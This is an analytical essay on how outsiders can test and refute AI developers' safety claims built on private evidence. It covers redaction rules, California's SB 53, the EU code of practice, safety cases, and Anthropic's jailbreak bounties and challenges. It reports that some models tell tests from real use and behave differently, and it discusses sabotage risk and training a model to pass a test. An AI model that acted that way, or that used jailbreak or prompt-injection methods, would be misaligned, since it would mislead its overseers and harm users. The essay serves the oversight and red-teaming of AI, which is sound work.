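# Inviting Outsiders to Refute AI Safety Claims When Key Evidence Is Private

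## Safety claims and the evidence that stays private

Companies that build advanced AI models publish statements about how dangerous the models are and how well they have contained the danger. A safety claim is a statement that a model, a safeguard or a practice keeps some risk below a stated level. A safeguard is a measure that prevents people from misusing a model or the model from causing harm, such as a filter on its answers. Customers, governments and the public rely on safety claims because few of them could run the tests themselves. But developers withhold some of the evidence because it would help attackers or rivals, so anyone who doubts a claim has to challenge it without seeing all of the evidence.

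Developers have several ways to let outsiders check safety claims that rest on private evidence. They can pay people to try to break a safeguard, give outside testers access to models, show a chosen reviewer the full text of a report, or let an assessor work inside the company. Cryptographers have also worked on ways to check hidden evidence without revealing it. The value of each arrangement depends on whether an outsider who finds a claim wrong can get anything corrected.

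### Two safety claims

Most safety claims appear in system cards or risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the developer's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a longer, argued assessment of the risks from the developer's models, and the public version often omits passages. Both rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or take other action. For example, a model crosses one threshold set by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

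Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a claim about a safeguard for models that have crossed the Level 3 threshold or might have. Anthropic's own policy required protection that holds up against persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible and explained why it rejected them. The main obstacle is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that watch questions and answers and block dangerous ones. The attack Anthropic worried about most is the universal jailbreak, one method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions. Anthropic's claim, which is fairly modest and more specific than most, was that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five to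 ten.

Anthropic offered two kinds of evidence, a public challenge and automated tests. In the challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got through all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. But the challenge used earlier classifiers, and Anthropic warned that the smaller versions it deployed might be less robust. It ran the automated tests on the versions it was about to release. Those versions blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples, which Anthropic had made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions. They also blocked every prompt from an internal trial about planning an attack.

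An outsider can challenge part of this case by finding a jailbreak, but cannot rerun the internal trial. The whole argument also assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Critics can dispute that assumption, but they cannot inspect the work behind it, because Anthropic marked the details of its threat models (its account of who might attack and how) as internal only. It did publish a summary, name some of the experts it had consulted, and concede that its protection is weaker if an attacker needs only a little guidance.

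The other example is Anthropic's claim, in a February 2026 report, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 poses a "very low" risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means the model itself tampering with its users' systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A jailbreak either works or it doesn't, but this claim is a judgement about what a model would do, unprompted, across all the work people give it, and about whether anyone would notice. No single demonstration is likely to settle it, and much of the relevant evidence comes from inside the company. Anthropic therefore gave an unredacted copy of the report and other materials to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published its judgement in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

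### Why developers withhold evidence

Anthropic removed some information from its safeguards report before publishing it. In a note above the executive summary, the company gave three reasons: the full version contained proprietary information, material that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that it was still refining. Developers may also redact information to protect privacy or the security of their own systems, and they have a fair case for all five reasons. But some of these reasons also happen to spare the company much more criticism than others.

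The strongest reason to keep evidence private is that publishing it could help attackers. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards protect less well against approaches to these weapons other than the ones it had focused on. A list of those other approaches would help an attacker choose one. It would also be the most useful page in the report for a critic who thought Anthropic had focused on the wrong approaches. Details of a jailbreak the developer has not yet fixed would likewise be useful to both attackers and critics. In these cases the same fact is both dangerous and embarrassing, so even a developer acting in good faith will remove embarrassing information when it removes dangerous information.

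Similarly, a developer has to secure its model weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards. Publishing the details of that security would help a thief, but withholding them also hides any weaknesses.

Commercial secrecy is a looser reason for withholding evidence, since almost anything about how a company builds and tests a model might interest a competitor, including how few tests it ran or how little time it spent on them. The material removed can be fairly dull. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, writing for METR, said it had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that these removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

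Privacy is the company's weakest reason for withholding evidence, because users' conversations and testers' names seldom bear on whether a claim is true. People often mention confidentiality towards business partners together with privacy, but it can keep more relevant evidence from outsiders. Anthropic's policy required it to show that its safeguards also work when another company hosts the model, and Anthropic kept that whole part of its case internal for confidentiality reasons.

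The remaining private evidence is preliminary analyses, which a company may withhold even if publishing them wouldn't help an attacker or competitor. Unfinished work can mislead readers, which is a legitimate concern, but it is also where a company's staff write down their doubts. Of all the reasons for withholding evidence, saying that it is unfinished protects the company most directly, so readers should expect the best explanation for it.

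None of this is evidence that developers redact in bad faith, but outsiders can't tell an honest redaction from a self-serving one, so someone other than the company has to read the missing text. METR now states in its reports whether redacted material mattered to its conclusions, as in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Visible redactions are also only a small part of what stays private. In February 2026, Anthropic published a wider risk report with a section on the danger that its models might automate research and development. The public version lacked five passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR read those passages and also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. That further evidence was never in the report, so readers saw no redaction where it was missing, and the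 law treats omissions quite differently from redactions.

### What California's law gives a reader

In the United States, the main rules on redaction come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" ones, whose yearly revenue with their affiliates exceeds $500 million.

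A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card, which developers began publishing voluntarily and can now use to meet a legal requirement.

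The developer may redact these documents, but only where a redaction is necessary for one of five purposes:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law

The list of grounds for redaction does not include embarrassment or the fact that an analysis is preliminary. Developers that redact must describe the "character and justification" of the redactions in the published version, so readers are entitled to know roughly what kind of thing is missing and why. They owe this description only as far as the concern behind the redaction permits, so a developer that cites public safety could perhaps give a very short one. Developers must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

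The duty to keep the full text may matter more than the duty to describe the redactions. SB 53 gives readers no right to see the full text or challenge a redaction, and it creates no office to check redactions routinely. But if a dispute arises later, the original should still exist. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation, or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general. Those employees may well have read the unredacted version. Outside reviewers are in a weaker position because legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections late in the bill's passage, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

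The redaction rule covers only what a developer publishes to comply with the law, and the law requires only summaries of risk assessments. A developer must flag redactions, but nothing in the text requires it to flag what a summary omits. Instead of redacting an awkward test result and explaining why, a company could write a summary too general to include it.

The statute bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban is not limited to the documents the law requires, so it should also apply to blog posts and interviews. A summary that left out a decisive result might count as misleading, although the statute does not state this explicitly.

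Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
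- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

This definition covers Anthropic's claim about jailbreaks and probably its claim about sabotage, but it would not cover a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. An outsider who proves a safety claim wrong has therefore not shown that the developer broke the law. But a developer that repeated the claim after seeing good evidence against it would find it much harder to call the statement reasonable.

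SB 53's enforcement provisions are weak. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum yearly revenue for a "large" developer. The penalty clause names only large developers. An earlier version would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final text does not. The late changes that removed contractors from the whistleblower rules also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They took risk assessments of models in internal use out of public view as well, and developers now send summaries of these confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text seems to support the complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, that it has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves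 enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

As of November 2026, California was still working out how to apply SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) list basic choices still to be made, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. They also think the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, which implies that it has so far relied more on trust than on verification. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

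*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that an incident involving OpenAI fell outside the state's law. Under that law, loss of control over a model counts as an incident developers must report only if it causes death or bodily injury. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). He had already signed bills on independent audits of AI, which *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) summarises. The attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a further bill, according to *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026). The rules on outside checking may therefore be different in a year.

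### What the European code gives a reader

The European Union's counterpart is a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

A company that signs the code writes two main safety documents: a framework for managing risk in general, and a report on each model. It agrees to publish summarised versions of both "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The summary of a model report must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove whatever would undermine its safeguards or expose sensitive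 commercial information. It need not publish the summary of a model report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

The European code's measure on publication gives the public less than California's SB 53, which requires a company to explain the gaps in what it publishes. The code doesn't require a company to mark a removal or give a reason for it, and a company could argue that a summary was unnecessary in the first place. But the code gives the regulator more access than SB 53, which leaves the full record with the company. Under the code, a company must keep a detailed description of its safeguards and of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Neither arrangement lets an independent researcher see the evidence.

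### Three levels of correction

When an outsider finds something wrong, some of the ways a developer can respond are much more significant than others. From here on, "correction" means a change that an outside finding caused. Corrections can happen at three levels.

- **Text.** The developer changes what it has published. It withdraws a sentence, adds a caveat or restores a redacted passage.
- **Model or safeguard.** The developer changes the system, for example by retraining a classifier so that a jailbreak stops working.
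- **Decision.** The developer changes what it does about release or about the level of risk it declares. It delays a model, restricts who can use it, or concedes that the model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's claim about jailbreaks shows how a company can respond at one level without responding at the others. Suppose a researcher proved that effective public jailbreaks were available on half of all days. Anthropic could publish the worse figure and change nothing else. It could repair the classifiers without correcting the published figure. Or it could conclude that its safeguards no longer met its own standard and restrict the model until they did. Only the last response would mean that the model's availability had depended on the safety claim being true.

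Corrections to safeguards are the easiest to get, because they take little effort and don't call the broader safety claim into question. Anthropic reported that its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding defined kinds of failure) and its other testing had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had fixes for all of them. It kept its overall claim, which may well have been right, since it had never promised that jailbreaks would not occur. Still, a long list of repaired jailbreaks is poor evidence that outsiders can overturn a safety claim.

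Corrections to the text can matter a good deal, even though they look like the weakest kind, because regulators and other outsiders work from the published version. Corrections to decisions are the hardest to trace, because a company that delays a model usually has several reasons and may not want to credit a critic for one of them.

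## How to word a claim so that an outsider can refute it

Suppose a company announces that nobody can get its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anyone who gets the explanation has refuted the claim. That takes only an account and a working jailbreak, with no need to see the company's threat models, test logs or internal reviews. If the company instead announces that the risk of such misuse is very low, the same jailbreak doesn't contradict it, because a very low risk is not zero and whoever found the jailbreak may have no interest in weapons. The company can then fix the jailbreak without withdrawing its claim.

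One successful attack disproves the claim that nobody can break a safeguard, but even a thousand failed attacks can't prove it. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry, and he called a statement falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For an outsider to refute a safety claim that rests on private evidence, the outsider must also be able to make that observation. For example, "Our staff have never seen the model tamper with its own safety tests" is falsifiable, but mainly by the staff, because they know what they have seen.

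Absolute claims are easy to refute, and most of them are false. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model built on deep learning, and the company aims to make finding them take more time and resources. A developer that wants to make an honest, refutable claim therefore has to say how often attacks succeed or what resources they require. Anthropic made this kind of claim about how often effective public jailbreaks would be available. An outsider couldn't refute it with a single jailbreak, but could compile a long enough list of dates when such jailbreaks were available to do so.

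Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, separate descriptive claims from normative ones. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on a named test is descriptive, and anyone with the prompts, the scoring rules and the same version of the model can rerun the test. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative and goes beyond what any score can show. They argue that the claims with the largest consequences are now the hardest to reproduce. For instance, when a company reports that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons above some threshold, it almost never publishes the test procedure or the reason for the threshold. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list each safety claim with its scope and the material needed to check it. If even confidential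 reviewers could not see that material, the authors could no longer use the claim to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

### Taking "very low" apart

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. Such a label can change without any counterexample. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised a risk rating in August 2026 to reflect uncertainty rather than new evidence, and added that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

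An outsider can still challenge such a claim by criticizing the argument for it. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and it didn't have to show that the risk was high to do so. But outsiders can criticize an argument this way only if they can see its parts, and engineers have a standard way to lay those out.

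A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. The argument forms a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with an example about hacking. The top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Below it are two sub-claims:

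- The system would not make conventional cyberattacks easier in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

One good demonstration would contradict either of these, although an outsider can seldom test a commercial model without its safeguards.

Splitting a claim into components also shows how sure a developer must be of each one. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the hacking argument with seven components and calculated that a developer must be 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the whole, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A developer only 95% sure of each component would be about 70% sure of the whole. This assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. A developer with two separate arguments for the same claim could still support it if one failed. Even so, a critic may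 need to refute only one component to leave the top claim unsupported, which is much easier than proving the system dangerous.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls a reason to doubt part of such an argument a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak to support the claim, which may still be true. For Anthropic's jailbreak claim, a run of days with effective public jailbreaks would be a rebutting defeater. The fact that Anthropic's public challenge used earlier classifiers than the ones it deployed is an undercutting defeater, and outsiders can raise it only because Anthropic published it. When evidence is private, outsiders can still look for rebutting defeaters by themselves, but they usually need to know how the company ran its tests to find undercutting ones.

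Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that can tell a claim from its opposite. They recommend comparing the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, P(e | c), with the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, P(e | ¬c). One popular measure divides the difference between the two by their sum:

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

Suppose a safe model passes some test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, the measure (the difference between the two pass rates divided by their sum) is about 0.81, and a pass is strong evidence of safety. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, the measure falls to about 0.03. An outsider could make this objection without access to the developer's model, by building a model with a known flaw and showing that it also passes.

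Unwritten assumptions are also weak points. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies one in tests of dangerous abilities, where evaluators give a model safer stand-in tasks. If they can't get the model to do well on those tasks, they assume it probably lacks the dangerous ability. An outsider who gets much better results from the same model on the same tasks has found a defeater.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The electrician argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, and adds a side claim that nothing else matters. A doubter challenges the side claim because the light could work today and fail next month. The electrician investigates, finds that the doubt is justified, and has to extend the case to cover the future.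 In an AI safety case, the list of ways an attacker might proceed depends on the same kind of side claim, that the list leaves out nothing that matters. A critic can refute that claim by naming a realistic route that the developer left out.

Under their method, the whole case stays open until every defeater is resolved. If investigation confirms the doubt, the developer must change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless it judges the flaw minor enough to accept as a residual risk. If the doubt proves wrong, the record stays in the case for later readers. The procedure is good, but a developer running it alone can dismiss a doubt or accept a risk that outsiders would not. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the reasoning.

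Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI companies could fall into it, because much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, and that testing is only one step in the argument. They also found that a template for the hacking case cites evidence for its sub-claim about novel attacks but gives no argument connecting the two, so a critic has no reasoning to examine.

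### Seven things to settle in advance

For the parts of a case that outsiders can test directly, the developer should settle seven things before anyone starts:

- the version of the system, including the safeguards around the model
- the scope, meaning which harms, users and products the claim covers
- the test, including what an attacker may use and what counts as an attempt
- the threshold at which the claim fails
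- the dates on which the claim starts and expires
- the judge who decides whether a result counts
- what the developer will do if it loses

If a claim leaves out any of these details, the developer can explain away a failure by saying that the attack worked on an old version or that the harm was outside the claim's scope.

Publishing a threshold together with the result is not enough. As a funding pitch on Manifund points out, a developer that reports a model "passed at 85%" usually can't show that it picked 85% before the run. Before the run, the developer could publish either the threshold itself or a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint of a text that later proves nobody has altered the text. OpenAI has registered some thresholds in advance without publishing them, so the public has nothing to test against.

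The choice of judge can change the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and others in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every automated jailbreak detector the researchers tried, when those detectors saw only the answers. A judge who counts alarming answers would record a successful attack even if the instructions in them were useless. But a developer judging its own claim would be tempted to find that the instructions would never have worked.

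The last item matters because, without a promise to act, a developer whose claim is refuted might correct only the text. Capability thresholds already come with such promises, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls "if-then commitments", with a particular ability as the tripwire for new protections. A refutable safety claim can work the same way, with an outsider's successful attack as the tripwire.

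OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a good example to rewrite. It is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. No single event would refute that. The same announcement contains a sharper requirement, that the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems. But it doesn't say how many failures "robustly" allows. A refutable version might read as follows, with numbers invented for the illustration:

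> From October 1 to December 31, 2026, no user with an ordinary account who spends under 200 logged hours will get GPT-6 Astra, with its default safeguards, to write working exploits for more than 2 of 20 serious browser flaws. An outside laboratory will choose the flaws from those that browser makers patched in September, and will decide whether each exploit works. If a user gets working exploits for more than 2 of the flaws within these terms, OpenAI will restrict Astra's cybersecurity abilities to vetted users within seven days, and will keep the restriction until a repaired version passes the same test on new flaws.

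Each detail closes a loophole. The flaws have patches, so a winner doesn't give criminals a new way to attack. The limit on hours reflects OpenAI's view that jailbreaks exist but should take a lot of effort to find. Specifying an ordinary account matters most, because a claim about "Astra" that didn't name the type of access could be true for one user and false for another. On one set of tasks that involved creating exploits, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

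The rewritten claim is also much narrower than the original. It covers one kind of software and one kind of misuse, and doesn't cover the danger that Astra might attack a system without a malicious user asking it to. OpenAI would still need a safety case to connect this claim to "severe harm". Its published account of the safeguards summarizes a private report containing details that could help attackers, but a challenger could beat the 20-flaw test without reading that report.

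### What silence is worth

Suppose a developer publishes a refutable claim and three months later nobody has refuted it. How reassuring that is depends on what would have happened if the claim were false. Three chances matter:

- *q*, the chance that someone finds the flaw if it exists
- *r*, the chance that the finder reports it
- *s*, the chance that the report becomes public

The public hears about the flaw only if all three things happen, with probability *q·r·s*. If the flaw exists, the chance of silence is therefore 1 − *q·r·s*. If it doesn't exist and there are no false alarms, silence is certain. Let *p* be the chance that the flaw exists, as judged before the test. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that it exists despite the silence:

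*p*(1 − *qrs*) / [*p*(1 − *qrs*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table starts from a 30% chance of a flaw. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real AI model.

| Found (*q*) | Reported (*r*) | Published (*s*) | Chance the public hears of a flaw | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
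| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 81% | 8% |

In the first row, testers find half of all flaws and report most of what they find, yet three months of silence lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 26%. Letting the same testers publish everything helps slightly more than raising their chance of finding the flaw from 50% to 90%. If any of the three chances is zero, silence is no evidence against a flaw, however high the other two are. For example, the public learns nothing from the silence of testers who are forbidden to publish, even if they are brilliant and the company that hired them can learn a great deal from their work.

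The product of the three chances would have to reach about 0.88, or roughly 96% each, to bring the chance of a flaw down to 5%. Very few arrangements are likely to reach that level. A bounty can raise *q* and *r* by paying people to look and to report, but its terms may lower *s*.

Access affects *q* in particular. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, and they found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits. OpenAI then addressed those jailbreaks. Four private organisations with more limited access found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The results may not conflict, since the jailbreaks OpenAI's testers found might not have met those criteria either. Still, the outsiders' result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if they had seen as much as OpenAI's staff.

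A published null result is at least more informative than silence. *Missing data as data* illustrates the difference with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that nobody has burgled them, burglary is probably rare. If only 10% report this and the rest say nothing, it's hard to tell whether burglary is rare. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly says that when a drug trial reports no serious side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Developers could answer the equivalent questions by publishing how many people attacked a safeguard, including everyone who failed, what access they had and how many hours they spent.

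### The rule of three and its limits

Medical researchers use the rule of three to interpret a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. After *n* independent trials without an event, 3/*n* is roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the event's true rate. If the event has probability *x* in each trial, the chance that it never happens in *n* trials is (1 − *x*)^*n*, and setting this equal to 5% gives an *x* very close to 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and drug regulators now rely on it.

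If 300 attacks all failed, that would put the success rate below about 1%, and 3,000 failures in a row would put it below about 0.1%. These are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower. But even 0.1% matters for a product with many users, since a million similar attempts could produce up to about a thousand successes.

The rule works when each trial is like the last and like the cases that matter later. Attackers learn from their failures, unlike patients in a drug trial, whose results don't affect one another. An attacker might fail 299 times, which would suggest a success rate of at most 1%, and then on the next attempt find a method that works on almost every question. The success rate from then on could be close to 100%. Universal jailbreaks are dangerous because attackers can reuse them in this way and share them.

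The model can also break the rule's assumptions. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. An outsider may therefore learn little about ordinary use from thousands of clean trials in a setting that the model recognises as a test. In one test of Astra, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, and the model never attacked them. OpenAI acknowledged that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, and it expanded its discussion of such limits six days after publishing the system card.

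Some tests measure how well a model withstands repeated attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimated that prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) would succeed at least once in 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt would produce Astra's figure. In a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI used attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Results in this form are more useful to a critic than an average refusal rate because they show how quickly protection declines as an attacker keeps trying. They still depend on the attackers' skill, so a better attacker can make them obsolete.

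### Training to the test

If a developer states exactly what would refute its claim, it can train the model to pass that test and neglect everything else. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) devotes about three pages to the problem. Outsiders have little information for detecting it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, according to a 2025 transparency index, no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test material overlapped with its training data.

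Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI also took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts in that set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These precautions make the improvement more believable, but OpenAI chose them and carried them out itself.

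A claim can specify exactly how it will be tested without revealing the test questions. Under the rewritten Astra claim, OpenAI would know that the test uses 20 recent browser flaws but not which ones, because an outside laboratory would choose them after the model is finished. OpenAI could prepare only by making Astra refuse to exploit browser flaws in general, which is what the claim promises. A vague claim, such as that risk is "very low", does not stop a developer from training its model on the tests behind that judgement, and it makes such training harder for outsiders to notice.

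The objection is much stronger about scope. A developer that faces a penalty for losing will prefer claims it expects to win, and may work on browser flaws while attackers move to industrial control systems. Fresh questions can't fix that, so outsiders would need a say in which claims the developer has to make, and a safety case that shows how much of the danger those claims leave out.

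## Bounties for breaking a model's safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to attack the safeguards that stop their models from helping people build weapons. A bounty is close to an open invitation to refute a safety claim, because it pays for a counterexample. But the company chooses the model, the questions, the judge and what participants may say afterwards. Those choices limit what the public can learn from the result, especially when nobody wins.

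### From application to fix

Under the terms Anthropic described in February 2026 for its standing bounty, for example, a researcher applies through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. If Anthropic approves the application, the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement, opens a developer account and gets free use of a model protected by the classifiers. Anthropic can monitor the attempts and train on them, so it benefits even from attacks that fail.

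Participants may use the account only to try to get the model to answer eight harmful questions about biology. Anthropic gives them the questions but didn't print them in its report, so other outsiders can't judge whether the eight are typical. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and it warned that protection might be different if an attacker needed answers only to the easy ones.

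Software grades the submissions. In its 2025 public challenge, Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decide whether enough of the details matched. Claude refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later calculated that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all grades, and it regraded the attempts of two people who were stuck on the last question.

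By February 2026 Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and less for narrower ones. In May 2025, when the top payment was $26,000, it had calculated that a skilled attacker who needed about 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. That figure assumes the attacker succeeds, so the average from the public challenge is more relevant to someone deciding whether to enter. Anthropic paid $55,000 in that challenge for about 3,700 hours of combined effort, or roughly $15 an hour. Criminals might also pay for a working jailbreak, so Anthropic has contractors watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty.

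To fix a jailbreak, Anthropic can have language models write many variations on it and train the classifiers on them. It tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building a new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected that it could often fix a jailbreak within 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a deeper weakness might take weeks or months. In February 2026 it admitted that the jailbreaks it had learned of privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

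### A null result that didn't carry over

Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in the summer of 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. It offered up to $15,000 to invited researchers who could defeat a system it hadn't yet released. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an estimated 183 active participants in the bounty spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of the classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of them won the full prize, which required getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak.

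But the prototype refused too many harmless questions, which made it harder to break, and it was expensive to run. A filter that blocked everything would also have survived two months of attacks, so the result showed only that a system Anthropic considered impractical was hard to break.

Anthropic then reworked the classifiers and tested them with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Claude refused 0.38% more harmless requests than before, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic concluded that the new version was about as robust as the prototype.

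The public challenge followed in February 2025. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions, then four participants succeeded on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

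| | Prototype test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Invited researchers | Anyone |
| Participants counted | 183 active | 339 who passed the first question |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

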